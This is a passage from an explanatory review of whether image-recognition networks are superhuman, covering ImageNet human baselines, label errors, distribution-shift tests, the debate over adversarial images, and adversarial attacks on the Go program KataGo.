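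The calculation accounts for the choice of images but not the choice of person, which mattered far more, since A1 and A2 were about seven points apart.

Kaiming He and colleagues were more careful than many who later cited them. They wrote that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday categories in cases that people find easy. Their combined networks made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 classes, and could name a coucal (a bird) and a komondor (a dog), which few people can. But they missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants.

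### Five trained labellers

Top-5 scoring can give full marks to a program that can't tell similar classes apart, which matters for this comparison. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle but not its kind can list all five. Top-1 scoring avoids this, but it can mark a correct answer wrong when a picture shows several things.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) used multi-label accuracy instead. The labeller gives one answer, which counts as correct if it matches any label that expert reviewers accept for that image. Three of the researchers compiled the acceptable labels by reviewing all 182,597 distinct answers that 72 networks had given for 40,683 images. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet images had more than one correct label. For the typical network, multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than top-1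 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than top-5 accuracy. Top-5 accuracy, the measure behind the 2015 claim, had therefore made networks look considerably better than they were.

Five of the researchers then took the test themselves. They trained for about two months, with practice sets for the groups they found hardest, such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a woman who had judged dog competitions for 20 years. During the test they could look at the guide and at 100 training photographs per class, compared with 13 for A1. Each labelled 2,000 images over 28 days, at a median of 26 seconds per image. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected in 2019 by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

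The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent. "Objects" are the 590 classes of inanimate things. The best network had trained on a billion images from Instagram.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best network | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
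| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original ImageNet images, the best network of 2020 was more accurate than two of the five people and less accurate than the other three. The difference between the network and Labeller E was small, though a paired test, which compares the two image by image, gave a p-value of 0.037. All five people were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the networks of early 2015. On this evidence, the first claims of superhuman accuracy were about five years too early, at least when the comparison is with people who have had a couple of months' training.

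The labellers who took the test also helped to mark it, which is a weakness in the design. Labellers A, B and C had seen all the evaluation images and labels while drawing up the lists. They took a six-month break to forget them, and the team added D and E, who had never seen the images. In the final review, nobody could see which answers were their own, and the team mixed in answers from networks. D and E both scored higher than the best network, so memory doesn't explain the result, although D's lead was only 0.2 points.

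### Dogs against household objects

ImageNet has 410 classes of living things, including 118 breeds of dog. When Shankar and colleagues scored only the object classes, the five people's accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average and the best network's fell by half a point. All five people were wrong on ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while all 72 networks were wrong on 27 images, 19 of which showed objects. Every person and every network got two of the dog images wrong.

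The overall score depends on what the organisers put in the test. They chose 1,000 classes for a contest between programs. More than a tenth of these are dog breeds, but nobody meant that share to reflect how often people need to identify dogs. A test with fewer animals would have kept people ahead for longer, and a test of bird species would probably have put networks ahead sooner.

### Networks pass the best labeller

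*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with two newer networks. ViT-3B is a vision transformer with three billion weights, and Greedy Soups averages the weights of several trained networks. According to the 2020 labels, ViT-3B made 676 mistakes on the roughly 20,000 ImageNet images that Shankar and colleagues had reviewed. A panel of five researchers looked at all 676 mistakes.

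The panel had to research some of the answers. ViT-3B had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. A panellist recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was, and searched for photographs of that city's taxis. They were the same model with the same style of number plate, so the answer was right. The dough in the paper's title was an unbaked bagel, which the network had called a bagel. Of the 676 answers marked wrong, the panel decided that 298, about 44%, were correct or unclear, or that the image's own label was at fault. The other 378 were real mistakes.

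They then compared both networks with Labeller E on the 1,000 ImageNet images E had labelled in the 2020 study, and scored all three against the corrected labels.

| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both networks passed the best human labeller overall, which is the firmest evidence so far for the claim in its narrow form. ViT-3B led by only about 4 images in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and Greedy Soups by about 12. Nearly all of those 12 images show living things. On objects the person was still ahead by 0.2 points, but that is one image out of about 590, so it would be fair to call it a tie.

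With these figures, Labeller E would beat Greedy Soups only if living things made up less than about 6% of the test. The choice of classes could decide the winner for a wide range of tests in 2020, but only for a narrow range by 2022.

As in 2014, the comparison is with one person, this time E, the best of five. E was not at the limit of human ability. Shankar and colleagues expected longer training to raise human scores further, and a professional dog judge would presumably do better on dogs. Most of the human errors were about the names of animals, so a team that included a zoologist might well outscore the models. Few people would regard the score of such a team, or of someone who had trained for two months on ImageNet classes, as the human level.

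### The mistakes that remained

Vasudevan and colleagues sorted ViT-3B's 378 remaining mistakes into four types:

- Fine-grained errors (64.0%) confuse two similar things, such as two breeds of dog.
- In 14.3% of cases the picture shows something that ImageNet has no class for, and the network names a similar class. It called a chinchilla a hamster.
- Spurious correlations (13.8%) are cases in which the network seems to rely on the surroundings, or gives an answer that has nothing to do with the object.
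- In the other 7.9% the object is an unusual example of its class and resembles something else.

They also rated how bad each mistake was. A major mistake is one that a person who understands the class definitions would find obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. About 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes and about 36% of Greedy Soups' mistakes were major. Greedy Soups made roughly 90 major mistakes in 20,000 images.

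The training photographs explain some of these mistakes. ViT-3B answered "dishwasher" for a picture with no dishwasher in it. When the team looked up the ten training images that the network represented most similarly to this picture, eight showed piles of dishes with the machine out of view. The network also called a hammer standing upright outdoors a shovel. In all ten of the nearest training images, the shovels were also upright and outdoors. No other hammer in the validation set was outdoors.

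The team collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong networks had made a major mistake and called the set ImageNet-M. The four networks do badly on it because the pictures were chosen for their mistakes, so networks that weren't used in the selection are a better test. Most of the older ones, as far back as AlexNet, got between 10 and 25 of the 68 right, and the best of the newer ones, a fine-tuned version of Google's CoCa, got 42. A person who knows the classes should get nearly all of them. A network can therefore beat the best labeller's total by doing better on animals and still fail on pictures that the labeller would find easy.

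### Wrong labels and repeated photographs

When two labellers are both above 97%, errors in the answer key can determine which one scores higher. Later checks, summarised by Vasudevan and colleagues, found many more wrong labels than the 0.3% reported by the contest's organisers. Bird experts at Cornell estimated that at least 4% of the bird images were mislabelled. Another study, which used software to pick out suspicious labels and online workers to review them, estimated a rate of 5.83% for ImageNet as a whole. The studies count errors differently, which may explain part of the difference between their estimates. If the higher figure is about right, the error rates of 5.1% and 4.94% were no larger than the error rate of the labels, though top-5 scoring allows a labeller's answer to be correct for some mislabelled images.

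Bad labels can lower a person's score more than a network's. A person who correctly identifies a mislabelled bird loses a point. So does a network, but if the same mistake is common in the training data, the network can learn it and gain the point instead. Images with several valid labels can also favour networks, because a network can learn from a million examples whether ImageNet usually labels such images "desk" or "monitor". Expert review removes much of this advantage, but reviewers look only at answers that disagree with the key, so they miss a wrong label that every network repeats.

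Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 of the 50,000 validation images are exact copies of training images. Each has a different label in the two sets, so memorising the training label would not give a model the validation label. When the team removed the copies and retrained, accuracy stayed the same or fell by as much as 0.4 points, so memorised copies contributed very little. The experiment did not remove near-duplicates, such as two frames from the same photo shoot, which are harder to find.

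### Other ordinary photographs

A network can also do well on ImageNet because it has adapted to the way ImageNet's photographs were collected. ImageNetV2 is a mild test of this, since it has the same classes and its photographs were collected in nearly the same way. Shankar and colleagues found that every network lost accuracy on it, typically 5 to 8 points. The best network fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. The accuracy of each of the five people changed by at most one point. Even Labeller A, the weakest of the five, beat the best network on the new photographs.

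People had no problem with the change, so the new photographs can't simply be harder. The networks depended on details of the first set. Shankar and colleagues pointed out that networks had made almost no progress on this in a decade, and that a thousand times more training data had not closed the gap.

Later relabelling makes the drop look smaller. Vasudevan and colleagues took 100 of ViT-3B's apparent errors on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were correct answers or had faulty labels, about the same share as on the original set. If nearly half of the errors on both sets disappear, the gap between the two error rates also shrinks by nearly half. They compared networks with people only on the original photographs, so whether the networks of 2022 also beat Labeller E on ImageNetV2 is an open question.

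Two other collections are much harder. For ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, people at home turned household objects to odd angles, put them in rooms where they don't belong, and photographed them. Networks that had done well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it. For ImageNet-A, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected only unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. In 2022, Google's CoCa scored about 90% on ImageNet-A and about 83% on ObjectNet without any training on either.

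The rise in scores on ImageNet-A is less impressive than it looks. Vasudevan and colleagues note that a set made up of one generation of networks' mistakes may be easy for the next, because later networks don't share all the same weaknesses. ObjectNet's designers chose the angles and backgrounds without reference to any network's errors, so scores on it are probably a better guide. Those scores have improved a great deal but remain well below the same networks' scores on ImageNet.

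In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise or reduced contrast. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* reports the results, which include about 85,000 answers from 90 people. Networks had done far worse than people on such images a few years earlier, but the best ones, trained on very large datasets, now matched or beat people on most of the sets. However, each person saw an image for only a fifth of a second, while A1 had taken about a minute. Networks can therefore match people who get only a glance, but people given longer to look may well do better.

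Geirhos and colleagues also found that people and networks misclassified different images. They had seen the same thing in an earlier experiment with 16 classes, where different networks made remarkably similar mistakes, but a network and a person shared mistakes only slightly more often than expected by chance. Equal scores therefore don't imply that people and networks recognise images in the same way.

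### Scoring higher than the people who made the labels

People supplied the labels in all these comparisons, and any disagreement with a label counts as the network's error, so it isn't obvious how a network could score better than people. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) worked out conditions under which one can show that a model is better than the average annotator without knowing the true labels. Their method puts an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the annotator's upper bound, the model is more accurate.

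The ceiling comes from how often annotators agree. Suppose two annotators are right on shares p₁ and p₂ of the pictures. Whenever both are right, they agree, so they agree at least as often as both are right. People tend to find the same pictures easy, so both are right on at least p₁ × p₂ of them. It follows that

p₁ × p₂ ≤ share of pictures on which the two agree.

When there are many annotators, their average accuracy can be no higher than the square root of the average agreement between pairs of them. If pairs agree on 81% of the pictures on average, the average annotator is right on at most 90%.

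The lower bound on the model's accuracy comes from how often it agrees with the annotators' pooled label, for instance the majority vote. Some of that agreement may be shared error. Xu and colleagues assume that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as that particular wrong one. The pictures that only the model gets right then make up for those on which both make the same mistake, so the model's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the pooled label. Under this assumption, a model that agrees with the pooled label on 93% of the pictures is right on at least 93%, and so beats annotators who average at most 90%.

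The assumption about shared errors is the weakest one for image recognition. An ImageNet network learns from human labels, so if people consistently mistake a bee-fly for a bee, the network is likely to do the same. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on generated pictures of coloured shapes. Ten online workers named the most common colour in 100 of them, and ten named the most common shape in another 100. The assumptions held, but the networks had trained on generated pictures labelled by computer, so they had no human labelling mistakes to learn from.

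The certainty of the certificate also depends on the number of test items. In a language task where a program decides whether one sentence follows from another, the ceiling for people was 87.9% and the best model reached 91.9%. With 10,000 test items, the certificate was more than 99.9% certain. In a task of judging whether film reviews are positive, the model's lead was nearly as large, at 97.1% to 93.9%, but with 1,821 items the certainty was only 62%. The tests of people on ImageNet used fewer still, 1,000 to 1,500 images.

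Xu and colleagues did not apply the method to ImageNet, and doing so would be hard because it needs several independent labels for every picture. They recommend more annotators than there are classes, which for ImageNet would mean over a thousand. A certificate would also show only that the network beats the average annotator. A1 beat A2 by about seven points, so a network could beat the average without beating the best annotator.

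### The claim in 2026

The best-known annual survey of the field still uses the contest's measure. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), states that the leading systems now "meet or exceed" the human level on several older benchmarks, including ImageNet. Its chart plots top-5 accuracy as a percentage of a human baseline. If that baseline is A1's 94.9%, a perfect program would reach 105.4%, so the line can never rise far above the human level. The report's wording is careful because it refers to named benchmarks, and it also holds for the stricter comparison with Labeller E. But the chapter's headline finding is broader, that AI capability is "surpassing human-level performance", and a reader who remembers only that would have the wrong impression about vision.

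The same chapter reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. (The web version, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), gives 50.6% for the model.) Clock reading is a visual task that children learn. The models tested are multimodal, meaning they take pictures and text together and answer in words.

Several studies compare people with multimodal models, with mixed results. On questions about partly hidden objects, *Bridging Perception and Language* (2025) found people at 94%, Anthropic's Claude at 93% and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 89%. People did far better than the models on other tasks. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports accuracy of 79% to 87% for people, depending on how many labels the picture had, and 24% to 38% for GPT-5. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025), the task was to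 decide whether an object in one image reappears in another, and leading models of that year scored more than 25 points below people. The people in that study were the researchers themselves, so its human baseline is weaker evidence than the others.

*Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tested the widest range of models, comparing 111 of them with 59 people. The task was to say which of several objects a person in a photograph was looking at. With three objects, people were right 88% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 46% of the time, while guessing would give 33%. Two other systems that had already reached the human level on GazeFollow, an established benchmark of photographs from the internet, scored 67% and 58% on the new pictures. As with ImageNetV2, accuracy fell on new pictures, but the drop here was much larger.

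None of these tasks involves naming objects, so they neither confirm nor overturn the ImageNet result. Newer models may also do better than the ones tested. The best direct comparison on object naming is still the one from 2022, between two networks and one well-trained person on 1,000 photographs.

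## The argument from adversarial images and the intended-task reply

By 2022 the best networks named the contents of ImageNet photographs slightly more accurately than the best person anyone had tested. Critics who point to adversarial images can accept that score. They deny that a higher score amounts to better recognition. Their argument has four premises:

1. Networks confidently misclassify images that people find easy.
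2. People have no comparable failure.
3. Such failures show that the network tracks something other than the object, such as a texture or a faint pattern in the pixels.
4. A higher score without tracking the object is not better recognition.

Proponents of the argument from adversarial images conclude that networks don't recognise images better than people, whatever their scores. Here, a network tracks an object if its answer changes when the object changes and otherwise stays the same.

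Szegedy and colleagues, and many researchers after them, established premise 1 for ordinary networks. Experiments can test premises 2 and 3, and some evidence counts against the critics, since some adversarial images also mislead people who see them only briefly. Premise 4 concerns what "better recognition" means, so no experiment can settle it. Someone who rejects premise 4 can accept the other three and still call the networks superhuman.

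### Who argues this way

Few critics defend all four premises, and their conclusions vary widely in strength. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) drew one of the mildest in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They noted that image classifiers match and sometimes surpass people in a number of contexts, but that even the best remain vulnerable to adversarial images. From this and their own work on the board game Go, they concluded that greater capability doesn't automatically bring robustness, though they did not deny that a vulnerable machine can be superhuman.

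Goodfellow and colleagues, who compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, argued only as far as premise 3. Other researchers drew conclusions about how far networks resemble the human mind. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020), who is sceptical of such inferences, quotes a paper that found "an astonishing difference in the information processing of humans and machines". That claim is about similarity, and a machine could process images very differently from people and still do it better.

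Filip Piekniewski's blog post *Just how close are we to solving vision?* (2016) was much blunter. He filmed a street and some office corridors, then ran a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on whole frames and three crops of each. The network often got the gist of a scene, but many of its specific labels were absurd. He wrote "So much for superhuman vision", and judged that even a child is orders of magnitude better at describing scenes. He attributed the reports of superhuman ability to ImageNet's many dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart. He used ordinary footage and left adversarial images for a later post, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone attacking the network.

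### The intended-task reply

Defenders of the superhuman claim answer that being better at a task means making fewer mistakes on the images the task presents, such as holiday photographs for a program that sorts them. Adversarial perturbations hardly ever arise by accident, because the effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Unless someone computes adversarial perturbations on purpose, they add almost nothing to the number of mistakes the network makes in use.

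This reply rejects premise 4, but it is consistent with the failures being real and with people being free of them. On this view, "better recognition" means a lower expected error on the task, so a network that achieves lower error by tracking textures is still better at recognition.

The intended-task reply holds only if the test photographs resemble those in the intended task and nobody who supplies pictures for that task has both a reason and the means to fool the network.

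### Average error and worst-case error

The two sides are using different measures of error. Let D be the distribution of pictures that a task presents, together with their true labels. The average error of a classifier f is

R(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it doesn't, and E is the average over D. So R(f) is the share of the task's pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The worst-case error within a perturbation budget ε is

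R_ε(f) = E[ max 1{f(x + r) ≠ y} ], where the maximum is over all r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

Here a picture counts as an error if at least one allowed perturbation produces a wrong label. The allowed perturbations include leaving the picture unchanged (r = 0), so the worst-case error can never be lower than the average error.

Suppose a network mislabels 10 of 1,000 photographs, and each of the other 990 has at least one small perturbation that would change its label. The network's average error is 1% and its worst-case error is 100%. The harmful perturbations may be a tiny fraction of the possible ones, in which case the error rate under random perturbations would stay close to 1%.

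Benchmark accuracy estimates 1 − R(f), and adversarial accuracy estimates 1 − R_ε(f), though the adversarial estimate is usually too high because attacks miss some harmful perturbations. The same formulas apply in principle to a person, but nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system, or show someone a million slightly different versions of a picture without the person remembering any of them. Researchers can therefore search for a network's worst case far more thoroughly than for a person's. Comparing the network's worst-case error with the human average error builds premise 2 into the measurement.

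### How many attacked images it takes

Neither measure includes how often an attack happens. If a share a of the pictures are adversarial, the overall error is

(1 − a) × error on ordinary pictures + a × error on attacked pictures.

In a hypothetical case, a network misclassifies 1% of ordinary images and every adversarial image, while a person misclassifies 3% of each kind.

| Share of pictures attacked | Network's error | Person's error |
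|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 3% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 3% |
| 2% | 2.98% | 3% |
| 5% | 5.95% | 3% |
| 10% | 10.90% | 3% |

The network and the person have equal error rates when 0.01 + 0.99a = 0.03, which gives a = 0.02/0.99, or about 2.02%. The network is more accurate than the person only when attacks make up a smaller share of the images than this.

The share of adversarial pictures at which a person would overtake the network depends mostly on how far ahead the network is on ordinary pictures. Greedy Soups had an error of 1.4% on the ImageNet photographs that it and Labeller E both labelled, while Labeller E, the best of the five people, had an error of 2.6%. If every attack fooled the network and none affected the person, that share would be about 1.2%, or one picture in 82.

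Counting every mistake equally also favours the network. An attacker will usually pick the pictures where a mistake matters most. If a mistake on an attacked picture does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold in the invented case falls from 2.02% to about 0.02%, or one picture in roughly 4,850. So "almost never" is too vague to support the reply. Whether one picture in a thousand is rare enough depends on the job and on how much harm the mistakes do.

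### The leopard-print sofa

The best-known example in informal versions of this debate is an ordinary photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover, not an adversarial image. In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave the photograph to CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, which labelled it as a big cat. He then tried several commercial services, and none recognized the sofa once he had rotated the picture by 90 degrees. He contrasted the result with headlines of the time about programs that outperform humans.

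His explanation starts with the network's training task, which included separate ImageNet classes for leopards, jaguars and cheetahs. Jaguars have large rosettes with a spot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes, and cheetahs have plain spots. A cat's outline changes with every pose, but its spots are visible in nearly all of them, so a network can tell the three apart from patches of their coats, ignoring body shape. Leopard-print sofas are so rare in the training set that this shortcut causes almost no errors there. Khurshudov pointed out that a person who has never seen one still doesn't take it for a cat. Adding more of these sofas to the training set would help with sofas, but he expected there would always be some other object with a misleading pattern.

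In November 2015, a commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong cited the sofa as a case of a classifier that seems to perform well and then breaks down on edge cases. The comment appeared under Kaj Sotala's *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety* (2015). Another commenter replied that "the classifier isn't breaking down", because it did well across the whole training set with little computation per picture, as its designers had trained it to do. This commenter added that people take at least 100 milliseconds to recognise anything, and that when they see each picture only briefly, they are less accurate than networks with about a thousandth as many neurons and connections. The commenter argued that even if people never made this particular mistake, it wouldn't matter, because "they make more total mistakes in other categories".

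That last remark is the intended-task reply in its simplest form, and it drew three objections:

- Someone asked for a study showing that people are less accurate on pictures from outside ImageNet. The defender offered one that compared networks with the visual cortex of monkeys, and said that the results carried over to people.
- The same critic thought speed a weak defence when the network was making mistakes "where humans would find the answer obvious". The defender replied that a network makes a single pass through its layers, so the fair comparison is with a person who has no time for a second look. But the defender also conceded that networks make some mistakes that people wouldn't make even in 150 milliseconds.
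- A third person rejected the phrase "edge case", because people see nothing out of the ordinary in such a sofa.

Later evidence gives the defender some support on the point about speed. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, the best networks mostly kept up with people who had only a glimpse of each picture. But a network that beats people under those conditions is superhuman only at recognition from a glimpse, and most people who look at pictures for a living can look for longer.

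The remark about edge cases concerns the distribution D. Leopard-print sofas are rare in ImageNet, so they barely affect the average error there. Patterned sofas are common in a furniture shop's catalogue, and a network that classified them as big cats would have a high average error there even without an attacker. The reply therefore works only for tasks whose images resemble the network's test images.

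In another branch of the thread, a commenter cited the papers by Szegedy and Goodfellow and their colleagues against the idea that networks learn "natural" representations of the world. The commenter argued that a natural representation should work on other datasets of the same kind, carry over to new domains, and withstand perturbations that people can't see. Scrambling the learned features with a random linear transformation should also make performance worse, though the commenter later agreed that this was a minor point. A defender of Sotala's essay accepted that many networks failed the perturbation condition, but read the Goodfellow paper as a sign that researchers were finding the cause and that future algorithms would avoid the problem. This prediction was too optimistic, at least for the next nine years. The most resistant CIFAR-10 network of 2024 still misclassified between a fifth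 and a quarter of the images under attack, depending on how one counts the disputed pictures.

### Whether vision was nearly solved

In February 2015, nine months before the sofa exchange, LessWrong users argued over the superhuman claim without relying on adversarial images. In *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, one user wrote that computers were not better than people at any everyday vision task. This user thought that papers reporting better-than-human results typically showed only that a program agreed with the labels more often than human annotators agreed with one another, and that the field should be embarrassed by such papers. Another user replied with the ImageNet error rates, including the 4.94% that had just come out, called machine vision "quite nearly a solved problem", and predicted that computers would beat people on all vision tasks within a few years.

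Several people objected. One doubted that ImageNet's labels were good enough for a 3% error rate to mean anything, and later checks of the labels supported this doubt. Another, a mathematician who had worked on computer input devices, questioned whether picking five labels from a list of a thousand is an everyday vision task. The mathematician also compared the human's errors with the programs' errors, and argued that missing small objects or objects at odd angles is a failure of vision, but that not knowing dog breeds or the list of categories is hardly one "in any useful sense".

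The mathematician also gave two reasons why the average might mislead in either direction. An input device can work well 99% of the time and still be almost unusable because of the other 1%. But the best chess programs beat the best people overall even though, the mathematician thought, they still do some fundamental things worse. Vision might turn out the same way, but there wasn't enough evidence yet.

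The forecast about all vision tasks was wrong, or at least far too early. Eleven years later, according to the AI Index, people still read analogue clocks far more accurately than the best model. The mathematician's description of the errors has proved more accurate, since nearly all of Greedy Soups' lead over Labeller E came from images of animals.

### Three senses of "superhuman"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "superhuman", which people use in at least three senses:

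- A program is superhuman on a benchmark if it scores above a stated human baseline on a fixed set of pictures.
- It is superhuman on a job if it makes fewer mistakes, or less costly ones, than the people who would otherwise do the work, on the pictures that the job brings.
- It is superhuman in general visual ability if it does better than people across the whole range of things that people use their eyes for.

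Adversarial images can't refute a claim about a benchmark. Greedy Soups outscored Labeller E on the same thousand photographs, and results on other images don't change that.

When the claim is about performance at a particular job, the intended-task reply succeeds unless a critic can show that adversarial images appear often enough, or cause harmful enough errors, to outweigh the network's advantage on ordinary images.

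The argument from adversarial images applies most naturally to the claim that models have superhuman general visual ability. The intended-task reply is weak here, because no single task defines which images count. But a critic hardly needs adversarial images to reject such a broad claim, since models are worse than people at reading clocks and judging where someone is looking.

Adversarial images can also serve as evidence of how a network gets its ordinary answers right, and the reply doesn't address this use. ViT-3B called an upright hammer outdoors a shovel. Such pictures are rare, so the mistake adds almost nothing to the average error, but it suggests that the outdoor setting had been helping the network identify shovels correctly. Premise 3 is that perturbations reveal something similar about what networks respond to. If that is true, perturbations matter even if nobody ever attacks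 a deployed system.

A critic would still need premise 4, which is more plausible for some senses of "superhuman" than for others. A network that relies on the setting will lose accuracy when the setting changes, as networks did on ObjectNet's photographs of misplaced household objects. The premise seems right for general ability, because anyone who says a machine has better vision in general expects it to stay accurate after such a change. The premise is false for a benchmark, because the claim is only about the score. Whether it holds for a job depends on how much the pictures vary. If they vary little, the network can keep giving correct answers for reasons that have little to do with the object, with no loss to the employer.

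### Go programs that lose to weak players

Image-recognition networks lead people by about one percentage point on ordinary photographs, and people can dispute whether this is a lead. Go allows a cleaner test because programs are far better than people at it. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one, and later programs are much stronger. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download.

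KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best human players. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but had no access to the weights. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

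Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It beat KataGo 99.9% of the time, but only when KataGo used no search. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained another adversary against the repaired program. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which the adversary surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. Against 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games.

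The adversary plays Go badly. Amateurs beat it, and *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, includes a convincing win by Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go. Yet the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used the ring strategy himself without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot had a nine-stone head start.

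People who knew these results disagreed about what to call KataGo. The strongest conclusion is the title of one post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A commenter on that post estimated that large rings in real danger probably arise in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so a network gains very little by using capacity on them. That estimate could support an intended-task reply. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, and David Wu, who developed KataGo, took positions in between. Gleave told Scientific American that his team had started to say "typically superhuman", and Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

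The Go case counts against premise 4. KataGo misevaluates large rings, which a beginner can learn to handle, so in that respect it doesn't track what matters on the board. But it would beat any professional who plays in the ordinary way, and it would be odd to deny that it is the better player in those games. So a machine can be better at a task on average and still have a weakness that no competent person has.

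Go also shows a weakness in the reply. How often a position arises in natural games is a good guide to how often a program will face it only while nobody is trying to produce it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) makes the same point about the rings, which rarely occur in games between people but which a straightforward strategy produces reliably. A Go program's job is to beat opponents who want to win, and a ring is a legal way to win that any opponent could learn after 2022. For image classifiers, the strength of the reply likewise depends on whether the people who supply the pictures want the classifier to fail, which varies by use.

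The size of the average lead matters here too. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of ordinary games against professionals and 3% of games against opponents who use the ring strategy, while a professional wins 50% of the ordinary games and 100% of those against the ring strategy. The professional would have the better overall record only if more than about a third of opponents used the strategy. In the invented image example, the threshold was 2%. Go programs have a much bigger lead in ordinary play than image classifiers, so they can face a much higher share of attacks and still be better than humans on average. This makes "superhuman on average" a more robust claim for KataGo than for any image classifier.

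### Attempts to repair the Go programs

Extra training on ring positions did not remove KataGo's weakness to them, which suggests that the weakness was not just a gap in its experience. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary then almost stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

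Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and added two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. They counted a program as "human robust" if nobody could make it commit a game-losing blunder that a person would not. The table shows how often each defended program lost to an adversary trained against it.

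| Defence | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the programs was human robust. All the adversaries in the table used some version of the ring. The differences between versions look slight to people and don't make the ring much harder to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one version often failed on the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a new trick that didn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary that used this trick won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

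With these defences, each program learned to beat the particular adversary it had trained against, and successful new attacks took more computing power. But the adversary that won 42% of games against the nine-round program used only about a quarter as much computing power in training as that program did. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, but their own experiments didn't close it.

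These results weaken the hope that getting better at the task will be enough to stop machines from failing in this way. KataGo was already far stronger than people and still had the blind spot. The results don't show that the same holds for images, where the attacks alter pixels instead of exploiting legal moves. But Tseng and colleagues had chosen Go because it seemed a favourable setting for a defence, since the attacker has few options on each turn and a program need not give up ordinary strength to become robust.

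### Performance and competence

Premise 3 moves from what a network does to what it can recognise. Firestone, a psychologist, argues that this step needs more care than it usually gets. He borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has slipped but still knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who fails to understand Mandarin does not know the language.

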